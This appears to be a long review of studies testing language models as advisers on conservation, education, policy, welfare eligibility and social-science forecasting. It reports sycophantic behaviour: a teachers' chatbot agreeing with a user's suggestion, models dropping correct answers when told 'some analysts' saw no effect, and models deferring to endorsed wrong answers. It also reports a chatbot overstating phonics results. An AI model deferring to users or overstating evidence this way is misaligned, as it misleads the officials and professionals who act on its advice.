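About half of the errors under hybrid search seem to fall on the 17 per cent of questions where the search missed the right page. Suppose the models answer 91.4 per cent of questions correctly whenever one of the two pages they receive is the right one, as they did when the other page was random. To average 85.9 per cent overall, they must then get about 59 per cent right when the search misses. That is lower than their closed-book average, so the wrong pages may have misled them slightly, or those questions may have been harder.

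The closed-book scores are well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Iyer and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had learned some conservation science, perhaps from the database itself, which is free online. They are probably right, but the scores don't show how much the models relied on remembered evidence and how much on picking plausible answers. Someone who knew some ecology but none of the studies might rule out two implausible answers to each question, and would then score 50 per cent on average by guessing between the other two. Testing ecologists without access to the database would have given a useful baseline.

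To compare the models with people, two members of the Conservation Evidence team selected 45 clear questions from across the database. Six of their colleagues answered them with the website open and gave a link to the page they had used. These experts answered 94.8 per cent correctly on average. With hybrid search, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 97.8 per cent, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 95.6, and the other seven models scored between 86.7 and 93.3. Only Llama 3.1 8B was significantly worse than the experts. Hybrid search found the right page for 88.9 per cent of the questions, and the experts found it for 87.8 per cent. The experts took a median of about 140 seconds per question.

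Each question on this short exam is worth 2.2 percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the average expert is little more than one question. The result supports the modest conclusion that a 2024 model with a good search program can look up a fact in this database about as accurately as the people who maintain it, and much faster.

### From looking up a page to giving advice

The filters removed questions that were only about the database's effectiveness ratings, so a model could score full marks without assessing whether the evidence for an action was strong. The exam also didn't test whether a model can identify actions with no evidence, because the team left out the roughly 1,640 actions without a study. A good second exam would mix those actions with studied ones to measure how often a model invents a finding.

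Each question also concerned a single action, whereas a land manager usually must choose among several. Iyer and colleagues expect models to do worse on open questions that draw on many pages, and they warn that general chatbots used "out-of-the-box" are likely to misinform decision-makers. The closed-book scores somewhat support that warning, but the study didn't test advice, and many chatbots can now search the web.

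All ten models date from 2024, and the team does not appear to have published a rerun with current ones. Newer models would probably do better closed-book. They have little room to improve at reading a page, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered all 45 of the checked questions correctly when given the right page. More recent evidence on appraising research comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 on papers about microbes and cancer. The models' long answers were as similar to individual experts' answers as the experts' answers were to each other. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than a known right answer, but the finding suggests that newer models can criticize a study they are given.

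The Cambridge researchers are now building Conservation Evidence Copilot, a tool that answers questions in plain language and cites studies from the database. According to Evidence TAP's *News* page, it is open only to invited testers. The same project is extending the approach to education. The group is also automating the search for new studies. In *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science*, a fully automated system found 97 per cent of the studies included in an earlier manual review, as well as relevant studies the review had missed.

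### A chatbot for teachers

Teachers can already try something similar. The Learning Agency released a chatbot to help people navigate the Doing What Works Library, a federally funded effort to make research from the What Works Clearinghouse easier to use. It did so when cuts to the US Education Department's research arm raised fears that this knowledge would be lost.

In *Can the “Doing What Works Library” Really Tell Us What Works*, an article in the magazine Education Next, Hess asked the chatbot ten questions. He rated five answers informative, one obvious and four unhelpful. He had reservations about two of the informative answers and considered the other three clearly useful. Asked when to introduce fractions, the chatbot recommended a grade level at which pupils can start to understand them. When Hess said he had heard that print was better than screens, it agreed that print can be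 more beneficial. When he said he had heard the reverse, it responded with information about class discussions instead.

Hess admits that the fault could lie with the chatbot, the library, the underlying research or his own questions, and he asked no follow-ups. The conditions in the conservation exam suggest a way to find out, which is to give the model the best page in the library for each question and see whether its answer improves. Some questions may have no such page. When asked how best to teach geography, the chatbot recommended exercises in three-dimensional spatial skills to help pupils with math and science. It had probably retrieved the closest material in the library, when it should have said that the library had nothing on geography.

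Hess judged whether the answers were useful and did not check them against the research. In one answer that he rated informative, the chatbot said that pupils taught phonics often progress "several grade levels" by the end of the program. That would be a remarkable result for any school program, but the chatbot gave no effect size. It did not state how strong the evidence was in any of the ten answers he reproduces. Unlike a vague answer about fractions, a specific and overstated one doesn't show teachers that they need to look elsewhere.

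### PolicyBot

The People Lab, a research group at the Harvard Kennedy School, describes two roles for its chatbot, PolicyBot, in *How can we leverage LLM chatbots to support policymakers’ in understanding*. As an assistant, it answers policy questions from a curated collection of research. As a coach, it takes the user through the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence and whether it applies to their situation.

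Another study from the lab shows why the coaching matters. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, gave 1,713 US local government employees pairs of hypothetical programmes with randomly varied descriptions and asked which they would recommend. Programmes with a large effect were 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than programmes with no effect. Being evaluated by a randomized experiment rather than a focus group added only 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents gave large effects just as much weight when the evaluation method was poor. They also thought programmes with large effects had been evaluated more rigorously, even though the descriptions gave no reason to think so.

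Only 0.7 per cent of the people the researchers emailed took part, and their choices had no consequences. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot could describe the strength of evidence perfectly and yet have little influence on what an official does. If it reports a large effect and then adds that the study was weak, many readers may remember only the effect.

The lab plans to test how PolicyBot's way of expressing uncertainty changes users' trust and their willingness to use evidence. It will also compare the tool with policy briefs and clearinghouses. It expected to start studies in summer and autumn 2026. The People Lab's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), from July, describes a prototype that real users were testing. By early December the lab did not appear to have published any results. It is also planning PolicyVal, a set of benchmarks for the accuracy, grounding and usefulness of AI tools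 on policy questions.

### What wrong suggestions do to caseworkers

A completed trial in a neighbouring field gives some idea of how professionals use such tools. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. The questions were about eligibility rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, so they had definite answers that experts could verify.

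The researchers gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so that they could set the share of correct ones anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the least accurate suggestions (53 to 73 per cent correct) scored 57 per cent, and those with the most accurate (96 to 100 per cent) scored 76 per cent. So even the least accurate suggestions helped on average, but caseworkers with nearly perfect ones still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored only 65 per cent.

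The researchers measured the damage from wrong suggestions on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received one. Caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right without help and 73 per cent with a correct suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered the unaided score by 18 points, to about the level of random guessing. The damage was worst on easy questions, which 75 per cent of the control group had answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

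On easy questions, a correct chatbot suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50, so a chatbot would have to be right roughly five times out of six just to do no harm. That estimate is very approximate because only four of the 35 questions were easy. On hard questions, where caseworkers knew little to begin with, a much less accurate chatbot would still help.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between the suggestions' perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. The caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and this did not vary significantly with quality. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they might catch more errors in ordinary work, or they might catch fewer because nobody would tell them that a question was a test.

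Real suggestions would probably contain a fair number of mistakes. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a chatbot built by Nava, the company that helped to recruit the caseworkers. The chatbot searches vetted documents, cites them, and is supposed to say that it doesn't know when a question is out of scope. It answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues also asked it 89 of those questions in open-ended form, and its accuracy on them fell from 85 to 76 per cent. They are now studying whether citations help caseworkers to answer more accurately.

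## Forty policy findings, some of them counter-intuitive

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), by the independent researcher Yanjie He, singles out questions where the plausible answer and the evidence disagree, which the conservation exam didn't do. It uses 40 published findings on public policy, including one on Scared Straight. Each finding comes from at least one peer-reviewed study that used a randomized trial or another credible method. Yanjie He also chose findings prominent enough that they had probably appeared in models' training data, so the exam covers known results rather than results released after a model's cutoff.

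Yanjie He sorted the findings by what an informed layperson would expect. Thirteen are "obvious", such as the benefits of California's tobacco control programme. Six are "ambiguous", such as the effect of US welfare reform on employment, which could plausibly have been positive or negative. The other 21 are "counter-intuitive". For example, violent crime falls when violent films are released, apparently because potential offenders are in the cinema.

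Fourteen of the questions ask for a yes or no, as in "Did the minimum wage increase decrease employment?" The other 26 are directional. They ask whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if the policy had not been introduced. Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, which makes 8,000 trials.

The models were right in 79.6 per cent of trials. They scored 98.7 per cent on the yes/no questions and 69.3 per cent on the directional ones, where random guessing would score 33 per cent. The yes/no result means little, because the correct answer to all 14 questions is "no" and a model could pass by always giving that answer. The directional questions are a better test, but they cover only eight of the 21 counter-intuitive findings, and the yes/no questions cover the other 13.

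| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 questions | 67.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 96.3 |
| 26 directional | 51.7 | 61.7 | 69.6 | 94.3 |
| 8 counter-intuitive directional | 43.2 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 94.5 |

These scores are averages over all five prompts, and the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and covers the 18 directional questions that are obvious or ambiguous.

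| Prompt | All 40 (%) | 26 directional (%) | 8 counter-intuitive directional (%) | Other 18 directional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 73 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 68.6 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 48 |
| Think step by step | 95.5 | 93.1 | 83.8 | 97 |
| List causes and confounders, then answer | 96.1 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 98 |
| Some analysts say it had no effect | 57.1 | 34.2 | 41.6 | 31 |

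### Daycare fines and concealed handguns

The two hardest questions were both counter-intuitive. One concerns daycare centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and the usual explanation is that the fine turned a moral obligation into a service they could pay for. Models answered this question correctly in only 39 per cent of trials.

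The question asks about a world without the fines, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model has to recall a surprising result and then reverse it. Someone who knew the study well could also reasonably answer "no significant change", because lateness would presumably have stayed where it was without fines. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model expected fines to work.

The other question, on which accuracy was 38 per cent, concerns American right-to-carry laws, which make it easier to carry a concealed handgun. The study behind the answer key found that these laws increased violent crime. Yanjie He calls this counter-intuitive because deterrence theory predicts that criminals will avoid people who may be armed. But the finding is obvious to the many people who expect more guns to lead to more violence.

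Yanjie He acknowledges that researchers still debate the effect of these laws, but the answer key has good support. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports supportive evidence that "shall-issue" laws, a common form of right-to-carry law, increase firearm violence. Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* also finds that research has generally linked looser carry laws to more violent crime. A careful adviser would give this answer and mention the dispute, but the exam cannot give credit for mentioning it.

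Other answers can be disputed too. The list includes the Head Start preschool programme as an obvious success, but Baron and Sawhill counted it among the federal programmes with weak or no positive effects in a randomized evaluation. Both may be right, since evaluations of Head Start have covered different outcomes and decades, but a one-word answer can't reflect that.

Half of the models' errors on the eight counter-intuitive directional questions were on the two about fines and handguns. The models answered the other six correctly about 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 68 per cent for the obvious ones.

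### Does step-by-step reasoning help less with surprising answers?

Yanjie He mainly argues that asking a model to reason step by step helps much less when the correct answer defies intuition. Compared with asking the question alone, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious directional questions and by 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones.

A regression expresses the same difference in odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. On obvious questions, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds by 17.3. That would take this model from 2.33 to about 40, or 98 per cent accuracy. On counter-intuitive questions the multiplier shrank by a factor of 0.278:

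17.3 × 0.278 = 4.8

The same model's odds would then go from 2.33 to about 11, or 92 per cent accuracy, so reasoning still helped a good deal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the factor is 0.14 to 0.56, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4 to 9.7. Average accuracy on the eight questions rose only from 70 to 84 per cent, partly because the average includes a few questions that models usually get wrong, and even a large change in the odds leaves accuracy on those low. At 5 per cent accuracy, for instance, multiplying the odds by 4.8 gives only 20 per cent.

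The difference is real within this set of questions, but intuition may not be the cause. After step-by-step reasoning, the remaining errors on the eight counter-intuitive questions add up to about 1.3 questions answered wrong every time. The fines and handgun questions alone could account for that. The regression allows questions to differ in difficulty but assumes that reasoning helps equally with every question in a category. Asking four models the same question ten times adds trials but no new policy findings, so the reported p-value (below 0.001) overstates the certainty of a comparison based on eight questions.

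The category averages give little sign that surprising findings are harder for the models. Across all prompts, the models scored 68.2 per cent on obvious directional questions, 69.0 on counter-intuitive ones and 72.9 on ambiguous ones. Three of the four models did slightly better on counter-intuitive questions than on directional questions as a whole, while GPT-4.1 did clearly worse.

Differences between questions account for 67 per cent of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. Yanjie He calls intuitiveness the dominant factor on this basis, but the regression already includes the three intuitiveness categories, so the 67 per cent measures differences between questions within the same category. Those differences could come from the questions' wording, their subject or how well known each study is.

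GPT-5.2's results are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that current models have a fundamental limitation here. Its error rate on the eight counter-intuitive questions was 5.5 per cent, or less than half of one question, so it must have answered each of them correctly more often than not, including the two that were so hard for the other models.

### Pressure to say "no effect"

The fifth prompt told the model that some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference and that other factors explained any change. Yanjie He describes this as a fictitious analyst consensus, although the prompt mentions only "some analysts". Accuracy on directional questions fell from 72 to 34 per cent, about the level of random guessing, and on the counter-intuitive ones from 70 to 42 per cent. Accuracy on the yes/no questions did not suffer, because "no effect" pointed towards the correct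 answer, "no".

GPT-5.2 must have resisted fairly well, because it got at least 71 per cent right even if all of its directional errors came under this prompt. The other three models therefore averaged at most 22 per cent, which is worse than guessing. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports similar deference. Language models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the person endorsing it had more stated expertise, and they became more confident in the error. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were about as susceptible as the rest.

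Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician also lowered its accuracy on directional questions, to 53 per cent. Of the errors, 65 per cent were "no significant change", so the model wrongly reported no effect in about three answers out of ten. Yanjie He interprets this as excessive hedging, which training that rewards caution could also produce. The model could also partly have been reading the question more literally, as with the daycare fines above, since an econometrician might well take it to be about change over time.

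The exam exaggerates the harm from both prompts because "no significant change" is never the correct answer to a directional question. In the large education trials, where only 23 per cent of programmes had a significant benefit, a push towards "no effect" would often have improved a model's answers. Yanjie He also tested pressure in only one direction, though an official is at least as likely to tell a chatbot that everyone agrees a programme works.

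*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that does include null results. Its 1,807 questions come from studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes the setting, the intervention or other cause, and the outcome measured. The model predicts whether the study found a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or a mixed result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best of 19 models, answering about 84 per cent of questions correctly in economics and 83 per cent in finance. GPT-5.2 got about 73 per cent in both, far below its 96 per cent on the 40 famous findings.

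Unless someone suggested that a policy had failed, models seldom predicted that it had. They correctly identified about 80 per cent of positive effects but only 18 per cent of null results in economics and 10 per cent in finance. Null results are scarce in top journals, so a model can score well there even if it rarely predicts them. They are much more common in rigorous trials of social programmes, where an adviser who missed four out of five would recommend many programmes that don't work.

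Lee and colleagues also tested how seeing the result of a related study affects a model's accuracy. On 124 pairs of comparable studies with different results, average accuracy was 56 per cent when models saw only the description of the study in question, and 44 per cent when they also saw the other study's finding. That finding was genuine, but the models applied it to a setting where it didn't hold. When the researchers falsified the related result across all 415 pairs, accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without any example. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in small tests on GPT-5 and Claude models, going beyond a low level of reasoning lowered accuracy on the falsified examples by about 10 points.

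Three economists each answered ten of the falsified questions and did even worse, getting 23 per cent right against 50 per cent for the commercial models on the same questions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people, too, are misled by plausible precedents.

### What the models remember

Yanjie He found no relationship between a study's citation count and how often models got its result right. Yanjie He infers from this that the models have learned the findings but fail to reason with them when they are counter-intuitive. Forty studies, all chosen for their prominence, are weak support for that inference, and citation counts are only a rough guide to what a model has learned.

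In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues asked models to name the study behind each of 68 questions from the economics exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 78 per cent of them. The average was 23 per cent for commercial models and under 1 per cent for open ones. Within each model, naming the study had no reliable link to predicting its result. Citation counts didn't matter either, across a larger set of 1,804 questions. These tests can't rule out recall, because a model may remember a finding without being able to name its source. But they do suggest that exam writers can't remove the influence of recall just by avoiding famous papers.

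### Whose intuition?

To check the labels, Yanjie He asked three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine to predict all 40 results. Each got 25 or 26 right, fewer than any model got on average. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the 21 counter-intuitive findings really defied a shared expectation, the three should have given the same wrong answer to most of them. But each must have got at least six of those 21 right, even with no mistakes on the other 19.

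Expectations about policy also depend on politics. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) found 1,056 cases in the same collection of economics findings where supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would predict different results. For example, free-market supporters would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment to stay steady. Commercial models predicted 61 per cent of these contested findings correctly, compared with 75 per cent of the uncontested ones.

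Commercial models were right 72.5 per cent of the time when the evidence matched the pro-intervention prediction and 64.1 per cent of the time when it matched the pro-market one. Seventeen of the 20 models studied showed a gap in this direction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. The researchers call this ideological bias, but the evidence may explain part of it. The pro-intervention prediction was correct in 58 per cent of these cases, and models chose it about 60 per cent of the time when they picked either prediction. A forecaster with no political leaning who followed the base rate would also do better on the pro-intervention cases.

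Many contested policies, then, have no single plausible answer for the evidence to contradict. A better exam would record what a large group of people expected before seeing the results, and count a finding as counter-intuitive only if most of them were wrong.

### True or false, 719 times

Models face a different problem when they judge hypotheses that researchers thought worth testing, because nearly all of them sound plausible. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles published since 2021. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true or false, and compared its answers with the studies' findings. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and 80 per cent with GPT-5 mini, a small model, in 2025.

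Guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right, so the researchers adjusted the 2025 score for chance:

(80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60 per cent

The same formula gives 53 per cent for 2024, but Washington State University's press release about the study, *AI gets a D*, gives 60 per cent for both years.

Even 60 per cent is too high. In 2025 ChatGPT correctly rejected only 16.4 per cent of the hypotheses that the studies did not support, up from 13.6 per cent the year before. It could therefore have reached 80 per cent overall only if at least 76 per cent of all the hypotheses were supported. Answering "true" every time would then have scored at least 76 per cent, and possibly more than ChatGPT. Adjusting for how often "true" was correct and how often ChatGPT answered "true" lowers the chance-corrected score to about 23 per cent at best.

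Answering "true" works fairly well for business journals, where most published hypotheses succeed, but it would work badly for the 141 large education trials. A model that recognized every successful programme but rejected only 16.4 per cent of the rest would judge about 36 per cent of those trials correctly.

Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported hypothesis isn't necessarily false. But their test required a model to accept or reject a researcher's idea, whereas the conservation exam and the 40-finding exam had models choose between stated alternatives. An official who asks a chatbot whether a proposed programme works is asking for much the same accept-or-reject judgement.

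ChatGPT did worst on hypotheses about when or for whom an effect is stronger, averaging 7.35 correct answers out of ten across the two years. It averaged 8.17 on simple effects and 9.29 on hypotheses about how one thing affects another through a third. Some of this difference could reflect how many hypotheses of each type were supported. If the weakness is real, it matters for advice, since a headteacher needs to know whether a programme will help the pupils in their own school.

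The researchers recommend asking the same question several times to catch unreliable answers. In 2025 ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9 per cent of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9 per cent. It changed its answer on the remaining 13 per cent, so repetition would expose some mistakes. But about 70 per cent of its errors came from hypotheses it got wrong every time, and repetition would not expose those. Yanjie He found a similar result with the 40 policy findings: taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 per cent.

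*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 744 published policy studies to test whether models can plan how to study a policy's effect, including the method, variables and assumptions. GPT-5.1 did best of the models working without extra tools, scoring 0.578 out of 1. The score measures how closely its plans matched the original studies, not whether it knew which policies had worked.

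## Survey experiments and megastudies: model forecasts against human ones

A model that gives the correct result of a published study may be reproducing it from its training data. To test whether a model can forecast, researchers need experiments whose results weren't in that data, and they need to know how well people do at the same task. Governments and charities already ask experts which untested ideas are worth trying. Experts can often tell which interventions will work better, but they tend to overestimate how well nearly all of them will work.

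### How well people forecast

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post studies and collect forecasts of the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good predictor of the effect the researchers found.

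DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that experts in a study's own field had no advantage. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so an official who trusts the most confident adviser will tend to choose badly. However, people who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than the rest. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend scaling forecasts down and giving more weight to people with a good record.

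Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, set a harsher test by comparing forecasts by 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with those of simple rules, such as "the intervention will have no effect". Three of the studies concerned nudges, light-touch interventions such as reminders. The gym and flu studies below are also megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions on the same outcome at once.

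| Study | Average forecast | Average result | Scientists' squared error | "No effect" squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to exercise | 2.5 extra gym visits a week | About 0.2 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| 22 sets of texts about flu vaccination | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| 126 trials by two US "nudge units" | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

Like the Brier score, squared error gives large misses extra weight, and lower is better. Predicting "no effect" had a much lower squared error than the scientists' forecasts in all three studies. Some of the scientists' error was noise, because individuals disagreed widely, and averaging their forecasts would have cancelled much of it. But averaging can't remove shared optimism. In the flu study, the shared overestimate of 2.41 people per hundred contributes 2.41², or 5.8, to the squared error, which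 is more than the 4.80 for "no effect". The same calculation gives 5.4 for the gym study and 11.4 for the nudge units, so even the average of all the scientists' forecasts would have had a larger error than "no effect" in each study.

Experience running nudge trials may make forecasts slightly more accurate. Scientists who had run more than five overestimated effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for those who had run none, though the difference could be due to chance. In another of the five studies, psychologists forecast whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. They gave the average finding a 54 per cent chance, but only about 32 per cent held up. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 per cent every time.

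Predicting no effect does well in these contests because most of the true effects were small. Forecasts can help identify which interventions are better and still overstate the effects so much that predicting zero would produce smaller errors.

### Turning simulated people into a forecast

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in Nature in July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could match human forecasters. They assembled 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different material, such as a message about climate change or no message, and then ask everyone the same questions. All 70 experiments used nationally representative US samples, and the researchers who ran them had registered their plans in advance, which limits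 their freedom to pick flattering results.

As the economist Steve Bickley explains, the team gave GPT-4 the message, the survey question and a description of a hypothetical respondent, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for a varied sample of respondents under each condition. They then calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the average answers, instead of asking GPT-4 to state it.

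Suppose the simulated people who read a message rate a policy 58 out of 100 on average, and those who read nothing rate it 52. The predicted effect is 6 points. This prediction can be accurate even if no individual rating is. For example, if the model makes every rating 10 points too high, the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates a correlation of 0.81 from the released data, using the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had a hypothesis. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and results lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

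Memorization can't explain most of this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that hadn't been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. The model may well have read about similar experiments, but good human forecasters draw on related evidence too. Prominent open models, whose weights anyone can download, also did well, so the result doesn't depend on one company's system.

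An earlier comparison had similar results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, collected forecasts of the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so the ability appeared within a single generation of models.

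In the Nature study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes. Bickley also reports that accuracy was generally good across demographic groups but somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

### Why megastudies are harder

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects less strongly than in the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Matching the experts is a modest achievement here, because they badly misjudged effect sizes in the gym and flu studies.

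Part of the drop probably comes from the design of megastudies. Across 70 unrelated experiments, some interventions will have large effects and others none, and a forecaster gets credit for telling these apart. A megastudy might compare 22 ways of wording a text message about the same vaccine. If nearly all raise vaccination by one to three percentage points, a forecaster who is typically off by two points can't rank them, although the same forecaster would score well on experiments whose effects varied more.

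Many practical choices resemble a megastudy. A health department that has already decided to send reminders wants to know which reminder works best, and a high correlation between a model's forecasts and the results of unrelated survey experiments is little evidence that the model can pick it. Models could be more useful earlier, when the department is choosing between very different approaches, but those approaches will often be programmes unlike anything tested in a survey experiment.

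### A perfect correlation with the wrong numbers

The main weakness in GPT-4's survey forecasts was size. They were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley. This is compatible with a high correlation, because correlation ignores any constant multiplier. Consider four invented proposals for raising a city's vaccination rate:

| Proposal | True effect (points) | Forecast (points) | Error of forecast | Error of "no effect" |
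|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The forecasts double every effect, so their correlation with the true effects is exactly 1. But their average squared error is 3.5, the same as for someone who predicts that nothing works, because doubling an effect misses it by as much as predicting zero.

If the city only has to choose among these four, the forecasts are enough, because they correctly rank D first. But suppose it already runs a mobile clinic that costs the same as D and raised vaccination by 4 points in a good trial. The forecast of 6 points makes D look better, so the city replaces the clinic with D and gets a rise of 3 points instead of 4. Comparing a forecast with a cost causes the same problem, because a programme worth paying for at 6 points may be a waste of money at 3.

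A trial of D would also be too small if its designers relied on the forecast. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so planning for twice the true effect means recruiting a quarter of the people required. A trial meant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would have about a 29 per cent chance. It could easily be inconclusive, like 40 per cent of the large education trials described earlier.

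GPT-4's real forecasts behaved much like the invented ones. In their reanalysis, Shao and colleagues found that the forecasts' squared error was only 10 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero. When they multiplied the forecasts for each study by a correction factor estimated from the other studies, the improvement rose to 66 per cent. This is about the largest improvement possible with a correlation of 0.81, since 0.81² is 0.66.

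Shao and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 came close enough to the human result for a statistical test to rule out a gap of more than 0.20 SD. GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a constant forecast of zero passed on 72. Most of the passes for zero reflect effects too small to matter much. On the other 84 comparisons, where zero failed, GPT-4 passed 16 times. A simulation that ignored the message would have passed fewer than two of these by chance. So GPT-4 did respond to what the messages contained, though the overall count doesn't show this.

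### No single correction works everywhere

Models overestimate some effects and underestimate others, so users can't correct every forecast by halving it. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small model, to predict how often people would click on different versions of news headlines. The differences it predicted between versions were 39 per cent as large as the real ones, so halving them would have made the forecasts worse.

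A much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also underestimated an effect in one test by Shao and colleagues, who simulated experiments in which people learned how many people in their country cared about climate change. Human participants changed their beliefs about social norms by 0.351 SD, and simulated participants by only 0.065 SD. The team had also preregistered four comparisons with the human results on what people intended to do. Sonnet came close enough to pass three of them, but predicting no effect would have passed all four.

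Other recent evidence shows that models still exaggerate effects. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), four leading general models and Chiron, a model designed to simulate people, simulated 15 studies. The general models' predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.54 to 0.70, and Chiron's at 0.87. Chiron's average error was 0.22 SD. The general models' average errors ranged from 0.80 to 3.90 SD, much larger than the typical effect of a social programme.

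Part of the problem is that the general models' simulated people gave answers that were too similar. An effect size is a difference divided by the spread of answers, so a model can get the difference right and still greatly overstate the effect size. A 5-point difference is 0.2 standard deviations (SD) if the answers have an SD of 25, as real people's might, but 1 SD if the simulated answers have an SD of 5. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes similar behaviour in opinion polls, where simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

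Models that exaggerate effects have difficulty identifying interventions that do nothing. The general models correctly identified only two to five of the null effects in the 15 studies, compared with 14 for Chiron. They found more of the real effects, 29 to 31 against Chiron's 20, but that is expected of models that predict a significant effect for almost everything. Chiron's tendency to predict fewer effects would be more useful where most interventions have little effect, as in the large education trials.

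### Answers that look human

A user who simulates a new programme usually can't check the predicted effect, because nobody has run the experiment. They can check whether the simulated people answer ordinary questions as real people do, but there is little agreement on whether this is enough. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the word "heuristic" for the common approach of treating simulated and real participants as interchangeable once a model has done reasonably well in a related setting.

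Li and Ji (2026) tested that approach in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. "Statistical realism" is their term for how closely simulated answers resemble human ones. It can differ from accuracy about effects. If a model overstates everyone's concern about the climate by 20 points, its answers are unrealistic, but the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. If it understates concern by only 2 points among people who saw no message and overstates it by 2 points among those who did, its answers look realistic, but its predicted effect is 4 points too high, which could be more than the entire real effect.

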